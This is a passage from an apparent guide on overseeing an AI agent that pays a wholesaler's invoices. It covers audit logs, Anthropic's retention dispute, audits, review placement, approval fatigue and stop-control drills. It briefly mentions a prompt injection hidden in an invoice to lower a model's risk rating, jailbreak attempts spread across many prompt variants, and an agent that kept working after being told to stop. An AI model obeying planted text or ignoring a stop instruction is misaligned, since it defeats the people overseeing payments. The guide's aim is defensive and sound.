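*Control 3.1*, an online guide to Copilot's controls, says that Microsoft keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, even for customers with the premium audit licence. It advises financial firms to set a longer period, because the licence's automatic one-year retention covers email and files but not Copilot interactions. According to Microsoft, audit entries do not identify the device, and auditing does not work for Copilot in Teams if transcripts are off. Microsoft also says that auditing does not yet support administrators' changes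 to Copilot, but its general page on Copilot auditing says that it does. Administrators can turn off the audit log, so the wholesaler should restrict that permission and set an alert for its use.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

A complete log can contain private remarks by staff as well as suppliers' bank details. If a clerk types, "Pay this plumber early, his wife is in hospital," the log will contain health information about someone who has never used the tool. For such reasons, some companies demand zero data retention, under which the model developer stores neither prompts nor answers after responding. Even then, Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, according to its *API and data retention*.

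On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It would keep prompts and answers from these models for 30 days on every platform, though on some the data would stay with the cloud provider. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works, and a system that discards each prompt immediately can't detect the pattern. Anthropic said its staff could read stored conversations only through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and that a tamper-proof log would record every access.

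Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost immediately, Reuters reported on 10 June, citing The Verge. Its lawyers were reviewing the new terms over concerns about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the fear that a rival could gain access to flagged material during an investigation. The restriction applied only to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, which made it narrower than some headlines suggested. Other Claude models remained available there under zero retention, according to The Free Press Journal.

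Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Nvidia also limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work, and that Palantir pressed for irrevocable guarantees of zero retention. The security specialists it quotes disagreed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called logging a fundamental part of security and compared the protests to early fears about cloud storage. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a company holding someone else's data should have duties like those of a person looking after someone else's goods, and should use the data only for the agreed purpose. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier can keep a log for security and still be liable for using it for anything else.

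A customer can still keep its own records when the supplier retains none. Anthropic's 30-day retention period let it search for misuse, but would have been far too short for the wholesaler's auditors. A buyer that wants both privacy and auditability can ask the supplier to store nothing and can keep the necessary records itself. If the buyer's logging fails, though, there is no second copy.

Anthropic eventually responded with a system, announced in September, that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. In November, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that an early version was about to become available. Despite that headline, customers still have to keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's software scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts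 the customer, who decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the underlying data. In the meantime, it has offered eligible customers temporary zero retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped design the system. The endorsements in the announcement come from companies that took part, so they are weak evidence of how well the system works. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has also announced a way to monitor for misuse without retaining those customers' prompts and answers. Neither company's system gives a customer the 16 months of payment records that the wholesaler needs.

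### Keeping a useful record with less personal data

If the wholesaler stores the record in its own cloud account, it controls who can read the record and when to delete it. But its own administrators could alter the record, so the record needs the protection against tampering described earlier. If the wholesaler holds the encryption key and loses it, the record is unreadable. Anthropic already warns that it can't return some transcripts while a customer's key is unusable.

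Redaction reduces the damage from a leak, but it can also remove the information needed to check whether a rule was followed. If the wholesaler blacks out every account number, nobody can check that the agent paid the account on file. The wholesaler could instead store a fingerprint of each account number, since the same number always gives the same fingerprint. It should compute the fingerprints with a secret key and keep that key away from the log. Otherwise, because a British account number has only eight digits, a computer could quickly find it by trying all 100 million possibilities.

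Different parts of the record can also have different retention periods. The wholesaler might keep the invoice, the proposal, the approval window and the approver's name for 16 months, but delete clerks' free-text messages after 60 days. An auditor could still find out who approved a payment and what they saw, but might not learn that a clerk had asked the agent to hurry. The wholesaler should keep the messages longer if a payment is under investigation.

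Access to the records also needs limits. The accounts manager could see the approvals, but reading a clerk's messages could require a stated reason and a second person's agreement, perhaps the data-protection officer's. OpenAI allows only a workspace owner to grant access to conversation messages. Anthropic records each use of its Compliance API in the same feed of events, so a company can check who has been reading its employees' chats.

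Employees need to know about this access, because the product may lead them to think their chats are private. ChatGPT users in a company workspace can lock a chat with a PIN, but the messages still appear in the compliance logs. A clerk who thinks the lock keeps the employer out may type something private. The wholesaler should explain in plain language what it records, who can read it and why. If managers start using the log to count the invoices each clerk processes, clerks will have a reason to approve quickly and to keep their doubts out of the record.

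### What certificates and outside reports attest

Suppliers often answer questions about records with a certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Certification means that an outside body found that the supplier has a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and improvements within a stated scope. It doesn't mean that anyone tested the supplier's agent on invoices, or that the agent reads delivery notes accurately.

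A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls, such as restrictions on access to data. The auditor applies up to five sets of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. The report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of employees who leave.

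OpenAI's SOC 2 Type 2 report illustrates the limits of such reports. *Codex Enterprise Compliance* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the latest one available in early 2026, which applied to several OpenAI products. It covered four of the five sets of criteria, leaving out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Its audit period ran from January to June 2025. OpenAI's audit events began to go missing that November, so a customer who read the report in January 2026 would not have learned about the fault from it.

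The wholesaler should therefore read the report itself and check which products, dates and criteria it covers and any exceptions the auditor found. If the audit period ended months ago, the wholesaler can ask the supplier for a signed statement about changes and incidents since then. These reports provide useful evidence about security, which a small buyer could hardly investigate itself. The wholesaler still has to test the record and the agent's error rate on its own invoices.

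### Audits against fixed criteria

An outside audit can better answer the buyer's question if someone defines what the tool must do. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The auditor breaks these requirements into conditions that can be checked against evidence, and the system passes only if it meets all of them. An impact assessment, by contrast, can list a system's risks without deciding whether it passes.

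The proposal borrows from financial auditing and calls for public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least the main results. The auditor must either have no contract with the audited company or work under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews the company's documents and verifies the evidence. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In an indirect assessment, the company tests it and the auditor examines the quality of that work. Indirect assessment is cheaper for large companies but protects less against rubber-stamping.

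The wholesaler could use the same method without publishing the results. Its contract might let an accountant check a sample of payments against the ten payment rules. A pass would still show only that the tool met the chosen criteria, so an audit of approvals could miss an agent that regularly overpays.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 shows that a required audit can produce little evidence. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of certain automated tools before employers use them for hiring or promotion. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

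*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, just under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs does. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

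The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb minimum in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may not have published audits because they stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply. Even an accurate ratio doesn't show whether a tool chooses capable people, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

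Official enforcement added little evidence. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Complaints are an especially weak basis for enforcement here because rejected candidates may not know that software was involved.

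The wholesaler's contract could fail in the same way if it requires the supplier to report only "significant" incidents and lets the supplier decide which those are. Months without a report could mean that nothing happened, that the supplier judged every incident minor, or that it never looked. The contract should define reportable events, such as any missing log entry or change of model version, and require a signed statement every month, even when there is nothing to report. The wholesaler can then check some of those statements against its own records.

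## Placing human review where it can change the outcome

Complete logs and audit rights help the wholesaler explain a wrong payment after the money has gone. To prevent one, the wholesaler has to check the payment before it goes out, and a clerk has to do any check that requires judgement. The point in the process where the review takes place and the conditions the clerk works under determine how many of the assumed 200 monthly errors the clerk stops.

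### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. When the clerk clicks "reject", the payment has to stop.
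- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the possible actions and their consequences. The clerk needs the order, the delivery note and the bank details on file, and the skill to compare them.
- Self-control means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through, which takes attention. An exhausted clerk may not have enough.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight.

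A tool can appear to give the clerk power without doing so. Sterz and colleagues call such false choices "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. A reject button would be another if the agent could keep sending a rejected proposal to other clerks until one accepted it.

Sterz and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that undermine a reviewer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, power, rather than treating time as a separate condition. A buyer should still require enough time for review, because time is easy to measure. If a proper check takes two minutes, a clerk who has to clear 60 invoices an hour can't check each one properly.

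Problems with incentives are harder to spot. A recruiter who has to invite the best candidates and also correct a tool's unfair rankings may find that the two duties conflict. A clerk whose manager counts the invoices paid each day may face a similar conflict. Rules meant to make reviewers careful can also backfire. If clerks have to write a report for every rejection but not for an approval, approving a doubtful invoice takes less work than rejecting it. Sterz and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but the wholesaler can easily guard against it by accepting "couldn't confirm the delivery" as a sufficient reason to reject and asking clerks to explain a few randomly chosen approvals as well.

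A reliable tool also makes it harder to stay attentive. On the assumed figures, 49 of every 50 proposals are right, so a clerk who stops checking will seldom notice any harm. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq dismisses memos telling people to "review carefully" as theatre, because people predictably rely too much on a system that is nearly always right. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training that confronts people with a system's actual errors. The wholesaler could collect wrong proposals from its tests and have clerks practise on them.

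The design of a reviewer's job also affects how well they do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the four conditions to this design and recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy. People are more likely to want to do the work well if it is satisfying, though designers can't rule out bad intentions. For instance, clerks could phone suppliers about the errors they find and propose fixes, instead of clicking through a queue all day.

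Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the use. The wholesaler has to set its own figures and tests, such as two minutes per invoice, three documents on the screen and a reject button that works every time.

### Blame without control

A clerk who has ten seconds per invoice and can't see the delivery notes will still be named in the record of a wrong payment. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people in this position take the blame for systems they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the person blamed.

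One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

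Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame fell on them and drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. She sees the same danger for the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. A few famous accidents can't show how often this happens, but the same conditions can easily arise in an accounts office.

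The four conditions help decide when blame is fair. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if the first three hold, though legal responsibility may follow other rules. A clerk who lacks power, knowledge or self-control therefore can't review payments effectively or fairly be blamed for errors. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone but had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice. Before asking a clerk to account for a wrong payment, the wholesaler should check what the approval window showed and how long the clerk had to read it.

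### Five places to put a review

The wholesaler can have a person approve the agent's plan, approve every payment, approve only flagged payments, check a sample afterwards, or watch the agent work. The assumptions in the table are a 15-minute plan review on each of 20 working days, 2,000 flagged payments, a sample of 1,000 payments, eight hours of watching a day and, again, staff time at £30 an hour.

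| Review | Catches | Tends to miss | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, before work starts | Wrong scope, such as paying disputed bills | Misread amounts and wrong accounts | 5 hours, £150 |
| Every payment | Errors visible on a single invoice | Patterns across invoices; single errors once clerks tire | 333 hours, £10,000 |
| Flagged payments only | Errors of a kind the flagging rules anticipate | Errors in payments that look normal | 67 hours, £2,000 |
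| Random sample, afterwards | Repeated faults that no rule anticipated | Most individual errors | 33 hours, £1,000 |
| Live watching with a stop control | Sudden bursts and other visible oddities | Plausible wrong payments | 160 hours, £4,800 |

An agent might plan to pay all undisputed invoices due by Friday and give a clerk the list to approve. The clerk can remove a disputed bill before the agent pays it, but won't see if the agent later reads £1,200 as £12,000. The agent could also pay invoices that aren't on the approved list unless the payment system refuses them.

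People seem to engage with plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to perform a single action. This may mean they read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and most single requests are probably harmless.

Having a clerk approve every payment is the only arrangement that puts every error in front of a person before the money leaves, but it delays every valid invoice until a clerk is free. Singapore's government, in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Some faults also don't show in any single payment. The Mondaq commentary describes how an agent's behaviour can drift over months while each action looks acceptable. For example, an agent might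 gradually favour suppliers who send reminders, and a clerk checking individual invoices would be unlikely to notice.

If clerks approve only flagged payments, the result depends on who or what flags them. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns against leaving this to a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A fraudster could hide a sentence in an invoice telling the model to rate it as low-risk. Fixed rules should therefore determine which payments must be reviewed. The wholesaler could flag every payment with new bank details, no matching order or an amount above £10,000, and let a model add flags but never remove them. AWS describes an insurance-style claims process in which the agent gathers evidence and drafts every decision. Routine cases go through, and exceptions wait for a person to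 confirm them.

A random sample prevents little on its own. If the wholesaler checks 10% of payments, the example figure in the EDPS checklist, the sample will contain about 20 of the 200 errors, and some of that money may be unrecoverable. But if one supplier's invoice layout causes 150 of the errors, about 15 of those should turn up in the sample, enough to reveal the cause. The Mondaq commentary recommends drawing samples outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers can't anticipate which cases will be checked. It also recommends audits that look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons, such as a correct payment that the agent proposed only because the supplier was familiar.

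Watching payments live is less safe than it sounds. At 500 payments in an eight-hour day, the watcher has about a minute for each, half the time a proper check needs. They can notice the same bank account appearing under six suppliers' names, but can't compare each invoice with its order. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles could be so dull that a person's mind would wander, and watching invoices is hardly less dull. Software should monitor the payments and raise an alarm, with a person on call to decide whether to stop the agent. This would reduce the 160 hours to the time spent answering alarms.

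These arrangements can make up for one another's gaps. The wholesaler could approve a short plan each morning, have clerks approve the flagged payments, review a sample of the rest and keep a stop control ready.

### Approval designs on agent platforms

The wholesaler can use only the kinds of approval its platform supports. Bedrock Agents, Amazon's platform for building agents, offers two. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* illustrates them with an assistant that books holidays for employees. In "user confirmation", the agent shows the user the action it intends to take and waits for them to accept or reject it. In "return of control", the agent hands the prepared action back to the company's own application. The user can then edit the action, for instance to move a holiday that starts on a Sunday by mistake, before the application carries it out.

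The difference would matter for the invoice that billed for 100 cartons when only 80 arrived. With user confirmation, the clerk can only reject the proposed £1,500 and start again, while return of control lets the clerk change it to £1,200 and release the payment. But the agent checked only the original figure, so if the clerk types £12,000, the payment system has to catch the mistake. In AWS's example, an employee with five days of leave could change a three-day request to 100 days, and only the application's own checks would stop it. Return of control also takes more development work, because the company has to build the editing screen and handle the execution.

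Other suppliers combine similar controls. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites for people, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. For Copilot Studio, a roadmap entry by Microsoft (2026) describes a setting that requires a person's approval before the agent uses a particular tool, such as one for payments, whatever the agent's instructions. The feature was still in development in September. Microsoft also offers approval processes in which an AI model decides at some stages and people at others, so "approved" in a log doesn't necessarily mean that a person reviewed the request.

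Microsoft plans a setting that lets the user approve a tool once for the whole session, which saves clicks but removes the check on later uses of that tool. AWS's guidance allows such standing approvals for routine work if they are narrow, auditable and easy to withdraw. The wholesaler might let a clerk pre-approve payments of up to £200 a month to the water company's existing account, but a standing approval for all payments would remove the review entirely.

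AWS also recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the main points highlighted. Because the agent's stated reason may have had little to do with its decision, the clerk should see the order and the delivery note before the agent's summary of them. Sterz and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement in which people see the system's answer only after reaching their own. This partly reduces the influence of a figure already on the screen, but people like such systems less. The wholesaler would also have to allow more than two minutes, which may be worthwhile for large payments.

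Each approval request also needs a time limit. If nobody responds in time, the safe default is usually to block the action and alert a second reviewer. The wholesaler should record both when the clerk received the request and when the clerk answered it. A very short gap suggests a hasty check, but a longer one is weak evidence of a careful check because it may include lunch breaks and other work.

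### Why more approvals can reduce safety

When an agent asks for approval very often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. A manager who adds approval steps may therefore make people less careful at the existing ones.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models this effect with 125 actions that a programming agent might take, such as deleting a folder or deploying code. Turan labelled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many hard cases. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run without review and the rest go to a reviewer, so lowering the threshold means more reviews.

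The reviewer in the model is simulated. Up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity, this reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that,

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never less than 0.2

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 35th review and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then tried different thresholds to see how many dangerous actions got through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the tired reviewer missed them.

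| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, reviewing every action let more dangerous ones through than reviewing about two thirds of actions. If the share reviewed is too low, too many dangerous actions skip review, but if it is too high, harmless requests take up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones.

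No human reviewers took part. The risk scores came from running the rules and the model, but one person judged the labels, and Turan assumed the fatigue formula instead of fitting it to data. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. The percentages are also high because the scoring system did badly on these hard cases, so the wholesaler shouldn't take 64% as the share of its invoices to review. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence that attention declines, because the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts.

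Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Two real clerks might differ similarly over an unusual delivery charge, so the wholesaler should write down when to reject a payment and when to ask a manager.

Turan limits the argument to judgements that no one can later verify. The wholesaler's clerks also have limited attention, but most invoices have a correct amount and account, so the wholesaler can measure how many errors the clerks catch and doesn't need to assume a fatigue curve.

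### How many errors remain

The effect of a review depends on how many errors reach the reviewers and how many of those they catch:

remaining errors = all errors × (1 − share sent to review × catch rate)

The formula uses the share of errors that clerks review, which can differ greatly from the share of invoices they review. If clerks review all 10,000 invoices and catch 70% of the errors, 200 × (1 − 1 × 0.7) = 60 errors remain. Suppose they review only the riskiest 2,000, which contain 75% of the errors, and catch 90% of those because they have fewer invoices to check. Then 200 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9) = 65 errors remain. The wholesaler would miss five more errors, costing £1,500, but save £8,000 in staff time.

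The saving depends on the ranking that selects the 2,000 invoices. The last column of the table adds the review cost to the cost of the remaining errors, at £300 each. All the shares and catch rates are assumptions.

| Review | Staff time | Share of errors sent to review | Catch rate | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 hours | 0% | – | 200 | £60,000 |
| All 10,000 invoices | 333 hours | 100% | 70% | 60 | £28,000 |
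| 2,000, good ranking | 67 hours | 75% | 90% | 65 | £21,500 |
| 2,000, weak ranking | 67 hours | 40% | 90% | 128 | £40,400 |
| 2,000, ranking no better than chance | 67 hours | 20% | 90% | 164 | £51,200 |

The selective review costs no more than the full one only if the chosen invoices contain at least 63% of the errors. It also depends on the higher catch rate, because if clerks still caught only 70% of the errors in the chosen invoices with the good ranking, 95 errors would remain and the total cost would be £30,500, more than for the full review.

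If a manager insists that clerks review every invoice but gives them no extra time, the same 67 hours spread over 10,000 invoices allow 24 seconds each. At that speed, clerks would have to catch about 68% of the errors to match the selective review. If they caught 20%, which seems more likely when they have no time to open the order, 160 errors would remain instead of 65.

The wholesaler has to check some of the 8,000 invoices the ranking leaves out to find out how good it is. These contain 50 errors with the good ranking and 160 with a ranking no better than chance. A careful check of 400 of them, chosen at random, would take about 13 hours a month and find two or three errors with the good ranking or about eight with the other. One month's result could be luck, but over three months the expected totals would be about 8 and 24, which are hard to confuse. Without this sample, the wholesaler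 could mistake a bad ranking for a good one, because the clerks would find few errors and the wholesaler would assume there were few to find.

The £300 is only an average, so if the wholesaler knows roughly how much each kind of error costs, it should use losses instead of errors in the formula. It might then review every change of bank details, even though most are genuine, and skip review for small delivery charges.

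### A drill for the stop control

Even good reviewers won't help much if a faulty update makes the agent send one wrong payment after another. Someone then has to stop the agent, and the wholesaler should run a drill to test whether they can. The drill matters most for the version that releases payments without waiting for a clerk.

The stop control has to work outside the agent. Typing "stop" into the chat only sends the model another instruction, and at least one agent has carried on after its user told it to stop. The control has to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system and halt scheduled jobs and any other agents it has started.

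Everyone who reviews payments should be allowed to stop the agent without asking a manager. A clerk who must stop it after two wrong bank accounts in a day can't wait for a manager to come back from a meeting. The Mondaq commentary says that stopping needs organisational backing, so that colleagues see it as expected behaviour and not as an overreaction. The wholesaler shouldn't criticise a clerk for a false alarm, which might cause an hour's delay. Restarting the agent can require a manager's approval, since a hasty restart is riskier than a long pause.

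Speed matters because the agent keeps paying until someone stops it. Suppose every payment goes wrong from 10:00, a clerk notices at 10:10, and the agent stops at 10:30 because nobody could find the password. At about one payment a minute and £1,500 a payment, the wholesaler would lose roughly £47,000, more than the £40,000 it could bear to lose. The daily cap on unchecked payments would halt them slightly earlier, provided the payment system enforced it. A one-hour delay before any money leaves would save the full amount. An agent that pays in batches could release the whole day's £750,000 in minutes, so only the cap and the delay would help.

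The drill could go as follows:

1. A manager picks an ordinary working day without telling the clerks and has a test copy of the agent send obviously wrong payments to a dummy bank account.
2. An observer notes when the first wrong payment appears, when someone notices, when that person uses the stop control and when the last action takes place.
3. The observer checks the payment system for actions after the stop. Even one means that the control doesn't fully work.
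4. The clerks account for every payment in progress.
5. They process invoices by hand for half a day, and then a manager decides whether to restart.

Payments in progress cause the most confusion, so the wholesaler should decide beforehand what happens to each kind.

| State when the agent stops | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Agent has read the invoice but proposed nothing | Invoice goes to the manual queue |
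| Proposal is waiting for approval | Proposal expires, and a clerk starts again from the invoice |
| Payment is approved but the money hasn't left | Payment system holds it until a clerk has checked it again |
| Money has left | Clerk compares it with the invoice and calls the bank at once if it is wrong |
| Agent has changed a supplier's bank details | Manager restores the last details that someone confirmed with the supplier |

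A company can fall back on manual work only if it has people who still know how to do it. AWS advises companies to document their shutdown procedures and to keep backup systems and staff who can run essential operations while agents are offline. If entering an invoice by hand takes four minutes, a day's 500 invoices would take about 33 hours, more than four clerks could do in an eight-hour day. A wholesaler that has cut its accounts team since buying the agent will have to choose which suppliers to pay first, and should decide the order before the agent goes offline.

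It should also set a target for how long the agent may stay offline. Before the agent restarts, someone has to clear its queue of any invoices the clerks have paid by hand, or the agent may pay them again.

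## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

The catch rates of 70% and 90% in the wholesaler's calculations are assumptions, and its clerks may do much worse. One reason is automation bias, which can make people disregard evidence that a machine's output is wrong. A clerk may have the delivery note for 80 cartons open on the screen and still approve payment for 100 because the agent proposed it and is usually right.

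Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. An agency can point to the official who signs off each decision and keep using a bad algorithm, even if the official rarely catches its mistakes. The argument depends on how many mistakes reviewers miss, which a company can measure for its own staff. Many companies would need to measure this, since *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

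### What people miss when they check an agent's work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each oversee a programming agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, in two it made a mistake that an automatic check caught, and in two it made a mistake that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

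Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes that passed the check (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but their confidence hardly varied. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a mistake. Seeing their results halfway through the session made little difference to their confidence.

Participants went beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal this error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer can therefore test the code and still miss the error.

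In 35 cases participants' tests produced evidence that could expose the mistake, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant, and in another four they recognised the mistake but failed to fix it.

Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17% of these mistakes and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests the wholesaler should choose reviewers who know its suppliers and orders, even if they have never used an agent.

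The share of mistakes resolved rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. They checked about as often as before, but targeted their checks better and better understood what they found. The feedback may have helped, or they may have improved with practice. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the researchers treat this result as suggestive.

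A better display might help reviewers find the right evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this idea in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, participants used its existing display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed.

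The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each design, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. An approval window that lists "read invoice, found order, checked supplier" could reassure a clerk in the same way without showing whether the agent did any of them correctly.

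In the third study, the researchers built a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step and screenshot. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, which is not a meaningful difference in a study this small. However, participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

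The accuracy figures also don't show what share of the wrong answers participants caught. Participants made 48 judgements with each display, half of them about wrong answers. The published averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the slight gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct ones. If the wholesaler tests a new approval window, it should count missed errors separately from wrongly rejected payments.

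### Approvals over months and within one session

These experiments were too short to show how people behave after months with an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on this from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

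Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action has little reason to interrupt. But the figures don't show how many errors either group missed. People interrupted for many reasons, in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those who reached 750 sessions and those who gave up earlier may also have differed from the start.

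Anthropic's later experiment measured how often paid testers caught a dangerous command. While 1,053 testers worked on programming tasks, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

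Anthropic published this result while announcing that the automatic check would become the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, and a clerk who would have to explain a lost payment might take more care. But the experiment resembles an accounts office more closely than the other two do, because dangerous requests were rare. Each tester saw one among many ordinary requests, whereas the agent in Dissanayake and colleagues' study made mistakes in two thirds of the tasks. People who often meet errors have more reason to look for them, so such studies may overstate how many errors a clerk would catch when 49 of 50 proposals are right.

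### Whether a person improves the result at all

Reviewers can also make results worse by changing payments that the tool got right. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect.

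The average covered very different cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance in decision tasks and gain it in creating content. If the AI was better than people, adding a person usually lowered its performance, but if people were better, the combination usually beat both. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

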